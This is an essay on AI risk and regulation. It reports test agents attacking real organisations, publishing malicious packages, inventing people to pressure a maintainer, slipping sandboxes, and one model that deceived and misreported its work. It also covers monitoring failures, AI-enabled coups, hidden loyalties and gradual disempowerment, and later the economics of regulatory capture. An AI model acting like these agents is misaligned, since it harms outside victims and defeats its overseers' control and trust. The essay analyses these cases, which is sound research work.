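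The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data and continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Its reasoning included the correct point that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

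The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident at the end of July, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had run two simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on somebody being vigilant.

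AISI is a public body with no product to sell. Companies had trained the models, but a government was running them, which fits the view that the danger does not depend on who owns or operates the system.

Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten are about one in twelve. These frequencies are hard to compare because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave the same way, and AISI warns against reading it that way.

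### Bad models or bad tests

All of this can be read as the result of human carelessness. The agents were pursuing tasks that humans had set, in tests that humans had failed to seal off, which is roughly LeCun's view of the Hugging Face incident. The programmer Simon Willison also held the humans responsible, writing in response to AISI's own report that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI had never told its agents what they must not do online. Anthropic judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools), and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

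There is strong evidence that OpenAI was careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings in the weeks before the attack. One of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI used software to monitor its models' reasoning elsewhere, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

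According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators even wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts. The dates make that seem unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents.

Those who fear AI systems can accept nearly all the criticism of the tests, because human error explains how the agents were able to get out but not why they tried or kept going. They can treat "it was only trying to complete the task" as a description of the problem rather than an excuse, since the theory predicts that a system trained to score well will sometimes see a rule, a security barrier or another company's property as an obstacle to a high score.

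The details of OpenAI's case favour this reply. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI had not known it was hacking, but the transcripts METR published a month later make that hard to defend. The instructions also named the one weakness each agent was allowed to exploit, so the agents were breaking the terms of the task. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. That is close to a direct observation of the first part of the argument, in which the scoring rewards something the developer did not want.

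AISI's evidence is less clear. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. In others, the agent had everything it needed for a proper solution and still targeted outsiders. AISI does not yet know when, or to what extent, the agents believed their surroundings were real. A false belief about the setting is still a reasonable explanation for much of what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, although Anthropic thought the model went too far.

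The theory that AI itself is the greater danger becomes untestable if its defenders count disobedience as confirmation and take obedience to mean only that the system is not strong enough yet. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and supporting software. This weighs against the theory, because behaviour that changes so much with the setting does not look like the product of a fixed hidden aim. The result is only partly reassuring, though. Very roughly, a hundredfold cut would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the login credentials that the others went on to use.

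A better test of the theory is whether overreach declines as models become more capable. Anthropic's most recent model was the one that stopped, though the company warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. OpenAI reports that its September release, GPT-6 Astra, stays within its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was much less likely to act destructively in realistic workplace tests. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessors to carry out an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

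The next version was worse on OpenAI's own measures. On 28 September the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less inclined to give up on hard work, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within limits. If the two do conflict, commercial demand for agents that finish the job will keep recreating the problem. The shelving is also slight evidence against AI being the greater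 danger, because OpenAI found the fault by testing and held the product back.

These incidents fall short of what the theory's defenders mean by loss of control. Nobody has reported that an agent in them copied itself to escape deletion or resisted being switched off. A large share of the runs in the Hugging Face attack ended abruptly on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack faded. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, some waited for service to return. Several agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others, which a system intent on its own survival would not do. This suggests that a group of agents can be persistent even when its members are expendable, though these agents also regularly got in one another's way.

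The harm was also far from grave. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs cause such behaviour, and whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances. Until these questions are answered, the incidents support the early parts of the argument, about training and supervision, much better than its conclusion. The experts' judgement in February that current systems could not escape human control still holds after the summer, though by a smaller margin.

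### Harm before release

The same events test the assumption behind Howard's policy, that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. Hugging Face was the victim of a model that OpenAI was testing, not of a product or a customer's misuse. Agents had been getting round their restrictions even earlier, during training. In May and June they found ways onto the internet, and on 26 June they obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service, which later broke down under their activity. The episode that led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models also began in training, when a different model reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Mint reports that an alert went out after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

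Howard could answer that a test is a kind of use, and that his rules would make OpenAI liable for the damage like any other user. That is a fair answer, and liability may be enough for a break-in on this scale. But it abandons the distinction between development and use, on which his policy depends. That distinction was easier to draw in 2023, when language models learned mostly by predicting text that people had already written. An agent learns by acting, so developing it means running it repeatedly, with whatever access its surroundings allow. Liability would not be enough if such a model ever became capable of irreversible harm, because a court would impose it only after the harm was done.

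His opponents' proposals also have a gap. Several of the safeguards that Anderljung and his co-authors proposed in 2023 focused on a model's release, but AISI now warns that capable agents may cause harm in research settings before the public has access to them. A check at release would have missed the Hugging Face attack almost entirely, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that carried out most of it.

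## The case that the two dangers are one

The first two camps disagree about whether powerful AI will obey its owner. A third group thinks the outcome is much the same either way, because most people lose the power to refuse. If AI obeys, a few people can rule without anyone else's help, and if it doesn't, the AI may not need anyone's help either.

### Why rulers and owners need people

Every ruler depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce something to tax. All of them can refuse, leave or do the job badly, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them content. Company owners face a milder version of the same problem. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

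The best reason for treating the two dangers as one is that replacing employees with AI would remove a check on both their employers and the AI. An employee can refuse a chief executive's order, and can also notice that an AI system is behaving strangely and switch it off.

The check would weaken unevenly, though. A government that automates its tax office still needs an army, and a company that replaces nine in ten engineers may depend heavily on those who remain. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Progress may be faster than they predicted. A seizure of power might also need much less automation, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

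### Taking power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

In the most direct route, a head of government or a general replaces human staff with AI systems trained to obey that one person instead of the law. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but these systems would not. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, and governments to write similar limits into their rules for using it. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging on this point, because some agents refused to take part but most of the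 others went ahead.

Another route is hidden loyalty, in which someone at an AI company builds a system that appears to serve its customers but actually serves that person. If the government and the army adopt the system, it would serve its builder inside both. Independent auditors could check for hidden loyalties, tighter security could stop a small group from tampering with training, and governments could buy critical systems from several suppliers.

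The two dangers are very hard to tell apart when a system has a secret loyalty. Such a system would pass its tests and later do something else, and so would one that had picked up a bad aim by accident. An auditor would use many of the same methods to find either, and would face the same difficulty if the system could tell a test from real use.

In the remaining route, which needs no disloyal software, company leaders or officials keep the best models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody can resist their power. Howard had a similar fear in 2023, but Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing access among several parties that can watch one another, rather than making every model public. 80,000 Hours suggests wide access where that is safe and, where it isn't, access for trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors.

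All three routes are speculative. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and a group that captured one government would still be far from controlling everyone's future. But the people best placed to seize power may also have the authority to remove the safeguards.

### Losing power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which nobody needs to plan a takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

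Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People earn money by working, and their spending steers production towards what they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, wages shrink as a share of output, and production shifts towards the wants of whoever now has the money. People might still be richer than today. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of these resources.

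The state changes for similar reasons. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs educated, productive citizens less. A government with automated police has less reason to worry that officers will sympathise with protesters. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted and carried out the laws and advised the politicians who passed them.

The government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because citizens would come to depend on the government for income just as it stopped depending on their taxes. This is a good objection to relying on payments alone, but not a reason to withhold them, since people without an income would have even less influence.

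Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly under claim one or claim two. Each AI system may do what its owner asks, yet the overall result may serve nobody. Even the owners may lose out, because they have to hand more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions isn't enough. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

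Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their citizens badly, which political scientists call the "resource curse." A government funded by these resources gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on states and companies, only more strongly, because oil runs out and extracting it still takes workers. AI companies would be the new rentiers, living on charges for something everyone else needed. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

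Their own evidence shows that the curse can be avoided. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains a democracy with a generous welfare system. So a government that doesn't need its people's work may still look after them, although Omanis relied on their sultan's judgement and could not vote him out.

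*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these slow scenarios, raises a more general doubt about the pace of change. It points out that the scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence, an assumption that could easily prove wrong. Mass unemployment might bring down governments or reduce the demand that pays for new data centres long before machines could run everything. Such a crisis would do harm, but it would also give people a chance to change course.

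### How each danger feeds the other

Competition is the most familiar link between the two dangers. A company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to test less and release sooner, so the race to control AI makes an accident more likely. A single developer with no rivals could be more careful. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and adds that one dominant country would face less risk of a great-power war and that fewer people could misuse dangerous models. But somebody would have to win the race first, and the prospect of permanent control would tempt all the competitors to take larger risks.

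A sole owner would also be a single point of failure. If the only advanced AI had a hidden flaw, no independent system could detect the flaw or replace the AI. Drago and Laine note that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, concedes that centralising the technology might make an AI takeover more likely for this reason.

A person who used AI to seize power would also create an opening for the AI to escape human control. They would have to give the system weapons, money or access to government computers, and could hardly rely on the people it had replaced to supervise it. The system might obey during the coup but stop obeying later, when the new ruler would already have removed anyone able to intervene.

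Fear of AI can also concentrate power. Drago and Laine expect governments to centralise AI development after some large disasters, such as a terrorist attack that clearly involved AI or a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI system. They expect governments to speed up their own AI development instead if the AI or the attackers came from a rival country. Centralising might be sensible in an emergency, but it could still leave a few officials in charge of the country's most powerful technology.

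A would-be dictator currently has to worry that the AI might turn on them, and 80,000 Hours lists this worry among the reasons power might stay spread out. Progress on alignment would remove that worry if it made AI reliably obedient.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose an unreliable system has a 20% chance of escaping control and a reliable one has none, but the owner of a reliable system has a 10% chance of using it to seize power. If better research raises the chance of a reliable system from 50% to 90%, the risk of escape falls from 10% to 2% and the risk of a seizure rises from 5% to 9%. The total risk falls from 15% to 11%, so the research is worth doing. If the owner's chance of seizing power were above 20%, the same research would raise the total risk.

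An AI that followed only lawful orders would be safer than one that did anything its owner asked, and alignment research could in principle produce either. Who chooses between them is a political question, and at the moment AI companies mostly decide.

### Whether the holder would be a company or a state

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked those he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted that this last choice was awkward for the head of an AI company to make. The companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, but they lack a state's legitimacy and its means of using force. Amodei deserves some credit for naming his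 own industry as a threat, though he ranked it last.

Five months later the American government showed how much power a state can exert over an AI company. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order included the company's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

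The Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be one method of getting Fable 5 to help with restricted cybersecurity work. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case.

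By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company had still not learned the reason for the order. The restrictions also followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes it harder to be sure that the safeguards were the government's only concern.

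Earlier in the year, the White House asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. In June the government gave an order, and one of the world's leading AI companies withdrew its newest products three days after releasing them. This is strong evidence that AI companies have not yet outgrown the state. The speed is reassuring to people who fear companies but less so to those who fear officials, because the officials used a power over a widely available model without having to justify it in public.

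But stopping a model is easier than directing one. The June order did not let the government use Mythos 5 for its own purposes, and the government would probably have needed Anthropic's staff to run the model well. The balance of power could also shift toward AI companies if governments came to depend on them for most of their revenue, as Drago and Laine expect.

A company and a state might share control of AI. 80,000 Hours imagines an American company that automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software, and by 2035 its executives steer nearly every important decision through the advice their systems give. The story is only an illustration of how a company's executives could control AI in practice after a government had formally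 taken it over.

If a state or an alliance of this kind is more likely to hold the power, claim one is too narrow. The estimate by nonplus also assigned most of the risk to routes involving a head of government. Breaking up AI companies would do little to stop a president with a loyal automated army, and 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of the companies could make it easier for an official to seize power, even while making it harder for an executive.

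### Whether merging the dangers hides a choice

Critics can accept every link and still object to treating the two dangers as one. A government may have to decide whether to limit the number of companies that can train frontier models. A limit would reduce the chances of an accident or a theft, but it would also leave fewer rivals able to check the leading company. Calling both dangers "loss of human control" does not help with that decision, and it may let a politician present a measure against one danger as a measure against both.

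Those who see the two dangers as one argue that many useful measures work against both. An audit that looks for hidden aims in a model can catch a secret loyalty to an executive as well as an aim the model picked up by accident in training. Better security inside AI companies makes it harder for a thief, an insider or an AI system to tamper with a model. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who has seen either kind of wrongdoing. A government that worried about only one danger might undervalue all of these measures.

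Drago and Laine go further and try to remove the conflict. They would first make society harder to damage, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Their plan also includes research on alignment and on restraining AI systems that might be misaligned. With these defences in place, fear of catastrophe would no longer justify keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Governments could then spread it widely and strengthen democratic institutions so that ordinary people kept some control over it.

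Much of this would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped, but the plan depends on taking the steps in the right order. Vaccines, secure software and reliable ways of restraining AI may take years to build, and a disaster before they are ready could produce the centralisation that Drago and Laine want to prevent. Until these defences are ready, governments have to choose how many people should have the most dangerous models.

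## Whether regulation protects large firms: evidence from other industries

Howard and Sacks expect safety rules for AI to protect the largest AI companies from competition. Economists have argued about the same effect in older industries for more than fifty years. They have shown that regulation can protect large firms, sometimes for decades, but how often it does is much less certain.

### Why a company might want rules

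In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would want regulation when it could ask for money. He answered that a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, whereas a limit on new firms leaves the benefit with the existing ones. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

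Producers can win even though consumers far outnumber them, because small groups organise more easily than large ones. Stigler took this explanation from Mancur Olson's work on groups (ProMarket, 2021). In an invented example, a rule costs 100 million people $10 each, and five firms share the resulting $1 billion. Each firm gains $200 million and can afford a great deal of lobbying, while hardly anyone will start a campaign over $10.

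Stigler tested his theory on state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits in the early 1930s, and the railroads, which were losing business to trucks, wanted them to be strict. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks. Organised interests clearly mattered, but the public's interest in keeping its roads intact apparently mattered too.

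An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed, and the truck study supports this. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version of the theory, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small innovator can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their high administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

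A company can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as its rivals' costs rise by more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) modelled an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones. Each small firm produces until one more unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. If a rule makes every unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm's profit rises if, at its old level of output, the price increases by more than its average cost does. For example, if a rule adds $4 to the small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $3, the dominant firm earns $2 more on each unit and its customers pay $3 more.

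Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss, and it works even if every rival survives. Salop and Scheffman added that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Their model explains when the strategy would be profitable, but not how many companies have used it. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory dealt with costs that vary with output. An annual safety audit costs roughly the same however much a company sells, so it protects large firms differently, by driving out small ones or discouraging new ones from starting.

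### Sincere campaigners and firms that profit

Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition for a day.

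This alliance doesn't require bad faith. The Baptists believe what they say, may be right about alcohol, and needn't know that the bootleggers exist. The bootleggers don't have to invent a danger, because the Baptists have already persuaded people of it. One person can even belong to both groups, as Amodei would if he sincerely feared AI and his company gained from his proposals. Hinton's and Bengio's sincerity therefore can't show that a licensing law would be harmless to competition.

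The details of a rule usually show whom it helps. A bootlegger wants a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle's main example is a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. The requirement applied even to stations that burned low-sulphur western coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the change, and so did producers of high-sulphur eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal. A limit on sulphur emissions would have let each station choose the cheapest way to comply.

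A company can also gain from a rule it did not ask for. Protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, yet its first-quarter profit rose 81% to $86.6 million. Many of the restrictions came from court decisions, and Yandle does not show that Weyerhaeuser lobbied for them.

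### What a fixed cost does

The effect of a fixed cost depends mainly on which firms the rule covers. The compulsory audit costing $5 million a year, for example, could apply to every firm or only to firms with at least $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if every firm pays | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
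| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $65 billion | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The exemption spares the smallest firm the cost of the audit, but a firm takes on the full cost once its revenue reaches $500 million. Suppose each firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before paying for the audit. A firm with revenue of $499 million earns $49.9 million. If its revenue grows to $500 million, the audit cuts its profit to $45 million, and it needs revenue of about $550 million to earn $49.9 million again. Its owners might keep it below $500 million, split it in two, or sell it to a larger company that already pays for an audit.

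GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends phasing out this kind of relief more slowly as firms grow. In the example, the cost could rise evenly from zero at $500 million in revenue to the full $5 million at $1 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue in that range would then bring ten cents of profit before this cost and add one cent to the cost, so growth would always increase the firm's profit.

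The example also shows that the fixed-cost objection has limited force at the frontier. A startup that can raise $2 billion to train a model will not give up over an audit that costs 0.25% of that. The objection is much stronger against a rule that covers ordinary developers or costs many times the official estimate.

### Forty years without a new airline

A rule can keep newcomers out without costing them much if it lets officials refuse them permission to operate. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between American states. By 1971, when Stigler wrote, it had not let a single new trunk airline (one flying the main long-distance routes) start. Trucking companies also needed a certificate to operate. The number of licensed carriers fell even though the amount of freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates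 arrived each year.

This is the best historical evidence for critics of licensing. In a September 2026 Townhall column, Erick Erickson cited the airline record against Amodei's plans for frontier AI and complained that Amodei had ignored liability, whose cost depends on what a product does. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written almost all of the column.

The comparison is weaker than it first appears. An applicant had to persuade the board that the public needed another airline, which is a question about competition, and existing airlines had every reason to argue against it. A safety licence would depend on whether a particular system was dangerous. An applicant could address that with test results, although a vague definition of "dangerous" would let officials easily refuse for other reasons. Stigler also does not say how many airlines applied, so readers cannot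 tell from the board's record how many competent ones it turned away.

Protection from competition also gives firms far less power than claim one is about. The trunk airlines had a sheltered market for forty years and never came close to controlling the country. Congress ended that shelter in 1978, after what Yandle describes as a combination of rising fuel prices, new aircraft, population shifts and economists' research. Howard could fairly reply that airlines never owned a technology that might help them keep Congress from acting.

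### What happened after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare markets before and after that date.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after enforcement began, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

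The large suppliers lost fewer customers than the small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured the effect on market concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. This index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose 25%, from 348 to 436. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Without the suppliers that Google and Facebook owned, the index would have fallen slightly.

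Compliance costs may not have been the main reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or lower legal risk. A small supplier could therefore lose customers who felt safer with Google, even if complying cost it nothing.

By the end of 2018 the index was back at 146, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The simplest interpretation is that the effect was mostly temporary, but regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because nobody was enforcing the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and they trusted the sudden change in May more than the slow recovery.

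Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on small producers. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

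The apps that disappeared mostly had few users. The new apps that were never released were a greater loss, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the loss of new apps would cut the benefit users get from the market by about a third. Their estimate doesn't count any benefit from better privacy.

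These figures depend on comparing the market before and after the law, because the GDPR applied to any app with European users and left almost no apps to serve as a control. New apps also became scarcer in Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's policies a less likely explanation for the fall in entry, though Google may still have removed some of the apps that vanished. The study measured the number of apps, and a drop in that number does not by itself mean that large companies gained control. The GDPR also covered hobbyists as well as large companies, unlike a law for frontier developers.

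### Whether small firms always pay most

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, cites a broader study as evidence that regulation has made large American companies more powerful. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to estimate compliance costs from regulatory documents covering every significant federal regulation from 1970 to 2018, and found that they rose by $1 trillion. When costs in an industry increased, small firms' sales, employment and profits fell, while those of large firms rose. Singla attributes 31% to 37% of the growth in market power to increased regulation. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' theory, but it comes from a working paper, and the result depends on how well a program can infer costs from legal text.

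Singla also found that large firms oppose regulation in general but push for rules that hurt smaller competitors. Researchers writing in ProMarket analysed more than 20,000 lobbying reports and similarly found that larger firms were more likely than smaller ones to support tougher rules with fixed costs. Their example is a 2009 tobacco law that required every cigarette maker to carry out expensive testing and reporting. Philip Morris could afford this far more easily than companies selling discount brands. The law also appealed to people who wanted less smoking, which fits the pattern Yandle described.

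In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang used data on workers' occupations and tasks to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill went on obeying regulations. The share was about 47% higher in firms with around 500 employees than in the smallest ones. If only fixed costs mattered, the smallest firms should have had the largest share. In an earlier version of the study, with Michael Simkovic as a third author, mid-sized firms' costs were nearly 40% above those of both small and large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*.

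Exemptions could produce this pattern, because a growing firm loses them before it is big enough to spread the cost. If so, the rules hurt the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. The measure leaves out work that firms pay outside lawyers and accountants to do, which the researchers, in a summary for the Cato Institute, consider a small part of the total. It also misses companies that never opened because the rules deterred their founders. Singla's result is compatible with this one, since a small firm may spend less on compliance and still suffer more from it.

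### When regulation restrains large firms

Governments have also used their powers against dominant companies. Regulation's *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts that a court found AT&T liable in 1983 for raising the costs of new competitors in long-distance telephone service. The case involved antitrust law rather than safety regulation, but it targeted the behaviour Salop and Scheffman described. The French data regulator fined Google €100 million in 2020 and €150 million in 2022, and Facebook €60 million, under privacy rules that may initially have helped both companies. The fines were small for firms of that size.

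Politics can favour small firms too. By Stigler's own figures, the smallest refiners received oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8% for the largest. A government can also lower a barrier it has created without abandoning its purpose. Since 1984, American makers of generic drugs have been able to rely on the original manufacturer's trials if they show that their copy works the same way in the body. New drugs still have to pass expensive tests, but makers of generic copies no longer have to repeat them.

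Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argued that scholars and commentators often allege capture on thin evidence. In Carpenter's view, a critic must say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to achieve it. Evidence that an industry gained from a rule is not enough. The owl case fails the test of intention, and the tobacco case may fail the test of public interest. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Only strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, is a good reason to oppose a rule altogether. In weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful but still worth having.

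Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), applied a similar standard to AI. They interviewed 17 sets of policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, the opposite of what Sacks describes. A company can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do nothing. The sample was small, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before any of the current bills.

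### Features that protect incumbents

The airline and trucking cases suggest that the most dangerous feature of regulation is an official's freedom to refuse permission. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals would all limit that freedom. A deadline for decisions would also help, because delay is expensive. Stigler cites an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5% to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. An established AI company could keep selling its existing model while it waited for a licence, whereas a startup might have nothing to sell.

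Fixed costs do the most damage when they are large compared with the other costs of entering the market, or when an exemption ends abruptly. Yandle would also look for stricter treatment of new firms than of old ones, and for rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. A law that required one laboratory's method of testing AI models would help that laboratory, especially if it held a patent on the method, while a law that set a maximum failure rate would let rivals find a cheaper way to comply. Vague rules could also favor the best-known suppliers, if Johnson and colleagues are right that customers turn to them when unsure what the law requires.

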